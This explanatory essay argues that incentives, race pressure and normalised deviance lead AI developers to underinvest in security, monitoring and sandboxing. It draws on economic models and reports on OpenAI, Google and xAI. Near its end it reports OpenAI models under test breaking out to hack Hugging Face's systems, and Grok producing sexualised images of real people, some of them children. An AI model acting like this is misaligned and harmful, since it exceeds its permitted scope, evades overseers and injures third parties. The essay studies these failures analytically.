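# Why AI developers underinvest in security and monitoring when they are rushing to ship

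## Why protection that users never see loses out to features

Companies that build advanced AI models run security and monitoring systems that their customers never use and rarely hear about. A company underinvests in these systems when it spends less on them than they are worth, counting the harm an incident would do to everyone, not only to the company. Researchers explained this kind of underinvestment long before today's AI industry existed, in studies of banks, software makers, factories and NASA. The remedy depends on the cause. If a company leaves out protection because doing so is profitable, laws, liability or agreements between rivals may have to change its incentives, whereas better engineering may be enough if the company made an ordinary mistake.

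### What the protection consists of, and who pays for it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their protective infrastructure is the systems and staff that secure and monitor their models, data and tests. Part of it protects the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers use access controls to limit which people and programs can reach them.

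Developers also need to protect their evaluations, the tests of what a model can do or tends to do, which they often run before release. They commonly run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to other systems. Isolation matters most when the model works as an agent, carrying out a many-step task with tools such as a browser or a command line, because an agent that escapes its sandbox can act on other people's computers.

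Monitoring means recording and reviewing what a model or a person does on the company's systems, so that somebody notices trouble and stops it. It requires logs, software that checks them, and people who answer alerts at any hour. Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Safeguards are the filters, instructions and reviews a developer adds to a model to stop harmful use or harmful actions. Customers encounter safeguards when, for example, a chatbot refuses a request, but they do not encounter access logs.

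The developer pays for the staff and computing that this protection requires, and may have to delay a release until the monitoring works, but the benefits extend beyond the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Most products mainly put the buyer at risk, so it makes sense to test a car, for example, just before selling it. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or an agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Companies often start using a model internally before they release it to the public, and a test just before release comes too late to catch dangers from that use. METR called internal monitoring, early security and some related measures "much more neglected" than testing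 before release, but it gave no figures, and the judgement is now almost two years old.

### Harm that falls on other people

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks even though they spent more on security, so a big security budget is weak evidence of good protection.

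An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Anderson illustrates this with economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Likewise, an AI developer will pay to keep a rival from copying its weights, but has less reason to pay for a monitor that stops its agents from damaging a stranger's server. If externalities are the main problem, protection should be stronger against losses to the company than against losses to others.

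Customers could correct part of this by paying more for a careful supplier, if they could recognise one. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), doubt that they can, and borrow George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and no owner of a good car will sell at the average value of $1,500, so the price drops towards $1,000 and only bad cars are left on sale. Software buyers likewise cannot tell how secure a product is, and in many cases neither can the vendor. Buyers can see features and which product came out first. Anderson therefore regarded the habit of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right "by version 3", which others put down to stupidity or a moral failing, as perfectly rational in many markets.

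Some kinds of protection are only as strong as the least careful participant's effort. Anderson and Moore compare this to a besieged city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. The more families there are, the more likely it is that one of them is lazy. Protecting model weights is partly like this. If several developers hold models with similar dangerous abilities, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one, so the most careful developer's spending on security protects the public less than it would if no other developer had such a model.

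### Work that nobody measures

Externalities explain why a company protects other people too little. A company may also leave its own property exposed, against its own interest, and the way managers reward their staff is a more likely explanation for that. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity, which the tests do not cover.

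Put features in place of the test scores and protection in place of curiosity. Let *t*₁ be the effort an engineer spends on features and *t*₂ the effort spent on protection. The employer observes only

*x* = *t*₁ + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise, and pays a wage of *ax* + *b*, that is, a fixed sum *b* plus a rate *a* for measured output. The engineer's own cost, in tiredness and time, depends on the total *t*₁ + *t*₂. One more hour on features raises expected pay by *a*. One more hour on protection raises it by nothing and is just as tiring. So whenever *a* is above zero, the engineer sets *t*₂ to zero, and even a small bonus has this effect.

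With *a* = 0, however, the engineer earns a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom reasonably assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, so the engineer does not mind how that amount is divided between the tasks and is willing to follow instructions. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the flat wage is the best contract of this form, even for an employee who does not mind financial risk. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The bonus would make the builder hurry, and the homeowner could not check what suffered. A bonus for meeting a launch date gives the staff of an AI company much the same reason to hurry.

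The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both. This is likely true of logging, since engineers already want logs for finding bugs. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI developer, this would mean a security team whose pay does not depend on launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not cover cases where the product team can overrule the security team.

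### Prevention that earns no credit

Even a manager who wants prevention may learn the wrong lesson from experience. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors, oil and telecommunications to examine why programmes to improve how a company works so often fail. In their account, maintenance and training slowly build a company's capability, and wear slowly erodes it. If staff stop maintaining the equipment, they gain hours at once, but capability takes months or years to fall. Output therefore rises before it falls, which gives the supervisor who put off the maintenance a "grace period".

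They show how this misleads people with a small calculation. A manager pressures a team to do six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff gain two of those hours through changes such as shorter breaks, and the other four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours of work, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When the team's capability later declines, more pressure seems to the manager like the obvious response.

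Promotions make the habit permanent. The companies that Repenning and Sterman studied rewarded people who rescued troubled projects, and those people then promoted others like themselves. An engineer at a car company gave the paper its title, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened." A project leader admitted to having built a career on such rescues.

Repenning and Sterman did not study security, and the simulations they show are of a hypothetical process. The benefits of factory maintenance may also be easier to see than those of monitoring. Good maintenance eventually raises output, which a patient manager can see. When monitoring works, the manager sees no incidents, but in most months there would have been none without it either.

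### Race pressure

Race pressure is the push to release sooner because a rival may release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

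Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. Against that, the cut adds *ε* to the danger if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

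When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the enmity between the two teams falls by half, both take full precautions. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case, more teams make it less likely that a weak one wins by skimping on safety.

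These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race, a single prize, and a disaster that wipes out the value of winning. Real developers release AI models several times a year and usually survive their incidents. The direction of the effects still carries over, as does the finding that teams skimp on safety even though they would share in the disaster. Race pressure can therefore reduce safety without any externality, though in practice the two are likely to occur together.

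In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies. They asked why drug makers, who also profit from being early, do not cut safety to beat each other to market. They answered that regulation, liability and market pressure already make a drug company pay for much of the harm it causes, whereas AI companies faced weaker forms of all three. But they noted that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that this would weaken the pressure to rush. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, although they did not believe this, in order to examine a bad case. OpenAI endorsed the general point when it published the work, warning in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019)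 that competitive pressure could lead AI companies "to under-invest in safety".

### Small departures that come to seem normal

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

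The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the Challenger launch decision was a case of misconduct when she went to the archives to study it. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalled expecting "amoral, calculating managers" and finding people who had followed their organisation's procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard.

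Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. Some were mixed. A flight with damaged O-rings would be followed by one with little or no damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others arose in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others came so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA stopped flights for dangers that everyone recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A monitoring team at an AI developer could come to discount warnings in the same way after receiving hundreds of harmless alerts, or after running the same test outside a proper sandbox many times without trouble.

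A separate safety team does not help much if the people it might delay control its budget. NASA's safety organisation, which did not stop the drift, got its money and authority from the agency it was checking. It could not run its own tests, and NASA cut the organisation's staff as the number of flights rose. After the accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety units were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck its wing, another problem that engineers had known about for years.

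### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer is ready to launch a model. Proper monitoring would delay the launch by three weeks, during which the developer would lose $60 million in sales to rivals, assumed here to be all profit. Monitoring would also cut the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. An incident would cost the company $300 million and other people $1 billion.

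Monitoring lowers the chance of an incident by eight percentage points, so its expected benefit is 8% of each of those losses.

| | The company | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost through delay | −$60 million | 0 | −$60 million |
| Expected harm avoided | +$24 million | +$80 million | +$104 million |
| Net effect of monitoring | −$36 million | +$80 million | +$44 million |

The company skips the monitoring, even though this leaves everyone $44 million worse off in total. If anything, the loss is larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out the rivals who pick up the $60 million in sales. Experience will probably not correct the decision, because nine launches in ten go well without monitoring.

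The company would choose monitoring only if something closed the $36 million gap. If it had to bear a share *f* of the harm to others, monitoring would pay once 24 + 80*f* reached 60, at *f* = 0.45. A fine or damages award of $450 million per incident would have the same effect if the company expected to pay it, but that is far above the fines in the US state AI laws now in force. A monitoring system that caused less delay would also work. At $20 million a week, the company would accept a delay of about eight days out of self-interest alone.

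If the main rival also waits until its monitoring works, customers have less reason to switch, and the delay costs only $15 million compared with launching at once. That is less than $24 million, so building the monitoring pays, and the same holds for the rival. Whether both companies build or both skip, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable, but the companies prefer the one in which they build. Anderson and Moore report a similar pattern from work by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal on shared risks such as fire and unscreened airline luggage, where the result can be anything from universal protection to none, depending on how well people coordinate.

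Whether a company waits then depends partly on how much it trusts its rival. If it puts the chance that its rival will wait at *p*, its expected cost of waiting is 15*p* + 60(1 − *p*) million dollars. That falls to $24 million only at *p* = 0.8, so the company has to be at least 80% sure of its rival before it waits. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate, and most of them have a counterpart here. High trust is a high *p*, low exposure means losing little by waiting alone, and low advantage means gaining little by launching while the other waits. The other two are a large shared gain if everyone cooperates and a large shared loss if nobody does. This result depends on the $15 million figure, however. If a company could use its rival's three-week pause to win more than $24 million in extra sales, it would skip the monitoring whatever the rival did, and a promise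 to wait would need some means of enforcement.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

A missing monitor or an open sandbox is not in itself evidence of any of this, because companies leave gaps for other reasons too. The best evidence of the reason is usually in internal budgets, schedules, tickets and messages from before the incident. Outsiders have less evidence, but they can compare two documents that the developer publishes. Its safety framework sets out which risks it tests for and what protection it applies at each level of capability, and the system card released with a model reports that model's safety tests. Sometimes outsiders can also draw on accounts from current or former staff, or from an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

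The most common alternative explanation is honest error. Someone misconfigures a server, or two teams each assume the other is watching the alerts. This explanation is convincing when the company had assigned people and time to the protection, nobody had warned of the gap, and the same kind of mistake appears in work unrelated to safety. It is less convincing if managers had refused a request for staff or brought the launch forward. Careless mistakes should also sometimes delay a launch or make a system too strict, so if nearly all of them save time, chance is a poor explanation. Even honest errors can have organizational causes. Mistakes can be "socially organized and systematically produced", according to a passage from Vaughan's book quoted in Columbia Magazine. Managers may not have known of a danger because their staff had learned not to bring bad news. At one company that Repenning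 and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

A company may also lack a defence because nobody had seen the threat before. The threat was not new if, before the incident, researchers had published the attack, the company's own testers had reported it, or a competitor had defended against it. A company also cannot give this explanation twice for the same kind of incident. Novelty is a better excuse for lacking a specific defence than for lacking a general one, because logs and network isolation are useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

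Some tests require safeguards to be off. An evaluator measuring the most a model could do in a cyberattack learns little if the model refuses to try. But refusals are part of the model, while the sandbox, the logs and the person on call are outside it, so the evaluator can remove the refusals and keep the rest. This distinction matters for the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which involved an OpenAI test environment. If the test plan lists each control that was removed, with a scientific reason and a replacement, that supports OpenAI's account. If there is no scientific reason in the plan for a missing monitor, or if staff mention the time it would have taken to set one up, that suggests incentives were the cause.

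Finally, the company may have judged, correctly, that the protection was not worth its cost. In the invented example, if an incident would cost other people $100 million instead of $1 billion, monitoring saves $32 million in expectation for $60 million in lost sales, and a regulator who cared about everyone equally might skip it too. Monitoring breaks even at $450 million of harm to others. An estimate is good evidence of a correct judgement if the company wrote it down before the decision, included harm to outsiders, and used probabilities that an independent expert would accept. An estimate that counts only the company's own losses is evidence of an externality, even if the arithmetic is careful, and an estimate written after the incident is very weak evidence of anything.

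## Safety work squeezed by launch dates at OpenAI, Google and xAI

AI companies seldom announce how much they will spend on safety, so outsiders rarely have a figure to hold them to. OpenAI gave one in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips that OpenAI also needs for its products.

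### The 20% pledge

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all said it never received close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

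Leike wrote when he left OpenAI that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the Superalignment team had sometimes struggled for compute. The team did research and did not run OpenAI's protective infrastructure, but Leike's complaint covered both the research and the infrastructure. According to NBC Los Angeles, he also wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security and monitoring.

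How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, most of it, a researcher said, on the oldest machines. That estimate is a share of all OpenAI's compute, while the pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the pledged base, still less than 5% a year. OpenAI would have been on schedule only if the pledge left most of the compute to the fourth year, and it closed the team long before that year.

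OpenAI could also argue that its pledge covered work on the problem by any team, since its announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. Its allocation records would settle that. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. OpenAI disputes the belief of researchers in the New Yorker's account that it kept the better chips for work that made money. But according to the same account, Murati told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic.

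The repeated refusals of requests for chips suggest a deliberate choice, though the motive is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, lost, and stopped working at the company. That left the team without the one person who had the standing to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", so the announcement benefited OpenAI before it had to provide any chips.

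### Testing GPT-4o in about a week

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first major model to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. Three people told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted the tests into a single week, and OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began.

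*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports nine days rather than seven, with people working 20 hours or more a day. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not move. According to the article's sources, this was because OpenAI wanted to take attention away from Google's developer conference, which would open on 14 May. If so, OpenAI set its deadline by a rival's calendar, which is an unusually direct form of race pressure. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes decide when it releases a model.

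A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the Post a more detailed defence. He had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners and promised more time in future.

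These preparations suggest that OpenAI was not indifferent to safety. But a fallback is useful only if an alarming result arrives before the launch, and Kahn and colleagues report that the team had not finished or verified all its tests by then. It had a preliminary judgement that GPT-4o was safe. According to a source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might rate "high" for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and had said it would not release a model with a high rating.

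OpenAI replied that the later tests used a flawed method, a claim that an outside expert with the data could check. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This second argument is weaker, because someone who has been convinced of something false by a chatbot is unlikely to report it as an incident.

Four months later, while OpenAI was raising as much as $7 billion, Altman pushed for a quick release of o1, a model designed to reason before answering. Kahn and colleagues' source said that Altman wanted to show investors OpenAI was still ahead, and that managers overruled many teams who thought o1 was not ready. Staff were still refining the model's behaviour weeks after the launch, work that is normally done before release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluation and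 that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

### From six months to days

Complaints continued after the promise of more time. On 11 April 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release o3, the successor to o1, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test the company's latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious.

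The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints, about which models were tested. OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before a model is finished, and a former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI had also promised to test models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on specialised material, such as virology, to see how much they could help a determined misuser. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models.

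OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI's safety practices remained rigorous and that the reports of reduced testing were not very fair. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and that the model would probably have performed better with more effort from the testers.

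### New rules, and a clause about careless rivals

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company argued that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing had to keep pace. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model goes through automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews the results and may ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI's leaders, who set launch dates, make the final decision and can overrule the group's recommendations.

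Two changes reduced what OpenAI had to test, one of them concerning fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed the update overall but wrote on X that the company had quietly dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. The new text mentions fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. That is reasonable as long as OpenAI's security keeps the weights from being stolen, because a thief could fine-tune the model too.

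OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, although GPT-4o had caused trouble in that category. The company said persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and would be covered by OpenAI's usage rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher at another organization thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

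The framework also lets OpenAI respond to other developers' releases. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

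There is a sound argument for the clause, because if anyone can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm. The conditions also stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other's. But they tie the minimum to the least careful developer, and the test of overall risk is easier to pass when each company is assessed separately. Suppose a careless release has raised the yearly chance of some disaster to 10%, and five other developers would each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each can say that its own contribution is small, yet together they raise the risk to 12.5%. OpenAI judges its own case, although the duty to announce any change would at least give outsiders something to challenge.

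### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI moved towards stricter rules in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The document kept the company's Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's own red lines. The Preparedness Framework's top level, Critical, calls for safeguards while a model is still in development.

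In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. For two weeks, the company paused training meant to prepare models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face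 breach*, the new monitoring required about 20% extra compute.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes during research, followed by close monitoring of internal use. These controls start long before launch week, when OpenAI ran the tests that caused trouble with GPT-4o.

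A pause in training is better evidence of a company's priorities than a pledge, because a pause immediately delays the company's own work. But the timing has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI says the changes were part of a wider tightening as models grew more capable, and not solely a response to the breach. A company that had underinvested because others bore the harm would probably also act once an incident damaged its own reputation.

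### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Many people considered it the most capable model on the market, but it still had no safety report when Obsolete wrote about it three weeks later. Google, OpenAI, xAI and other developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to assess the risks of their most capable models and to be open about how they did it.

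Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

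A late card does not prove that Google skipped or rushed tests. Google may have finished them before the launch and written them up slowly, or it may still have been running some. Dated test records would show which. The public used the model for three weeks without the information that the card was supposed to provide. According to Google's explanation, the delay was company policy, because it had decided that an experimental model did not need a card yet.

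That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had earlier released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the safety report that described it as a frontier model.

Google has since done better. It published a model card when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it reported separately on the tests under its own safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a repeat of the Gemini 2.5 delay could break the law.

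### Grok

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. The day before, Grok's account on Musk's social network X had praised Hitler, for which xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update to the chatbot's instructions. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called the release of Grok 4 irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

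The more serious failure came at the end of 2025, when X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or less, and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

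xAI had rules against this. Its usage policy prohibited sexual images of children and pornographic depictions of real people. But it had also given its image generator a "spicy" mode in August 2025, and journalists had quickly used that to make nude videos of a celebrity. The threat was therefore not new to xAI, quite apart from the many "nudify" apps already on the market. The company could also act quickly once it decided to. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying users, and within a week it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok would still make some such images.

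The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive restrictions on Grok, and that he had complained about limits on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three members of the safety staff left around the same time, according to CNN. xAI's press office sent reporters an automatic reply that accused the media of lying. X said it would treat anyone who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it, and Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

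Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general began an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The block on revealing edits came amid these actions, after nearly three weeks of public complaints.

Most of the victims had no dealings with xAI, which makes the episode a clear example of an externality. Race pressure explains less of it than it does of GPT-4o's launch. If CNN's sources are right, the main obstacle to stronger safeguards was Musk's belief that they made the product worse, and another month for the safety team would not have changed that.

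In court for his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk instead portrayed himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from a former OpenAI employee named Campbell, who said Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. She considered the risk small but wanted people to be able to rely on the process before the technology grew more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also gave the "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

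### Whether shorter testing is worse testing

The six months spent testing GPT-4 and the few days spent on later models are not directly comparable, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their tests and later teams could reuse them. A small update to a model that testers already know well also needs less work than a new model. The effect of cutting testing time depends on how much more a longer test would have found.

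One detail about GPT-4 gives a rough idea. According to a person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find a given danger on any day, and that finding it takes *m* days on average. The chance of finding it within *T* days is then

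1 − exp(−*T*/*m*).

With *m* = 60, a six-month test finds the danger 95% of the time and a one-week test 11% of the time. To do as well in a week, testers would have to search about 26 times as fast. Automation can achieve that for questions with a known answer, because a computer can put thousands of them to a model overnight. It helps much less with laboratory studies or with expert searches for something nobody has thought of. The 60-day figure comes from a single anecdote, so the calculation shows only how much automation would have to speed up the search.

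In its framework, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A developer could measure how much a short test underestimates a model. It could plot the model's best score against the hours testers had spent, and see whether the score was still rising when they stopped. It could also train a harmless but hidden flaw into a model and give one team a week and another team three months to find it. If the developer had tested an earlier checkpoint, it could repeat the main tests on the finished model to see whether the checkpoint had been a fair substitute. The easiest evidence to collect is a list, made before testing starts, of every planned test, with a note afterwards of which ones the team dropped and why.

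Without such records, the evidence supports the testers who complained, at least about dangers that nobody could yet test for automatically. METR expected that more effort would bring out more of o3's abilities, and OpenAI's own team did not want to repeat the GPT-4o schedule. There is much less evidence that rushed testing caused harm. The only specific miss anyone has reported, GPT-4o's persuasion rating, is disputed, and neither of the worst incidents came from a test that ended too early. Journalists had exposed the weakness in Grok's image tools months before the scandal, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

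## OpenAI's unmonitored test environment and the Hugging Face breach

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking skills. The outcome depended on who was monitoring the test and what they did when something looked wrong, so a longer test would not have helped. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates its decisions precisely enough for outsiders to judge them, although the company chose what to include.

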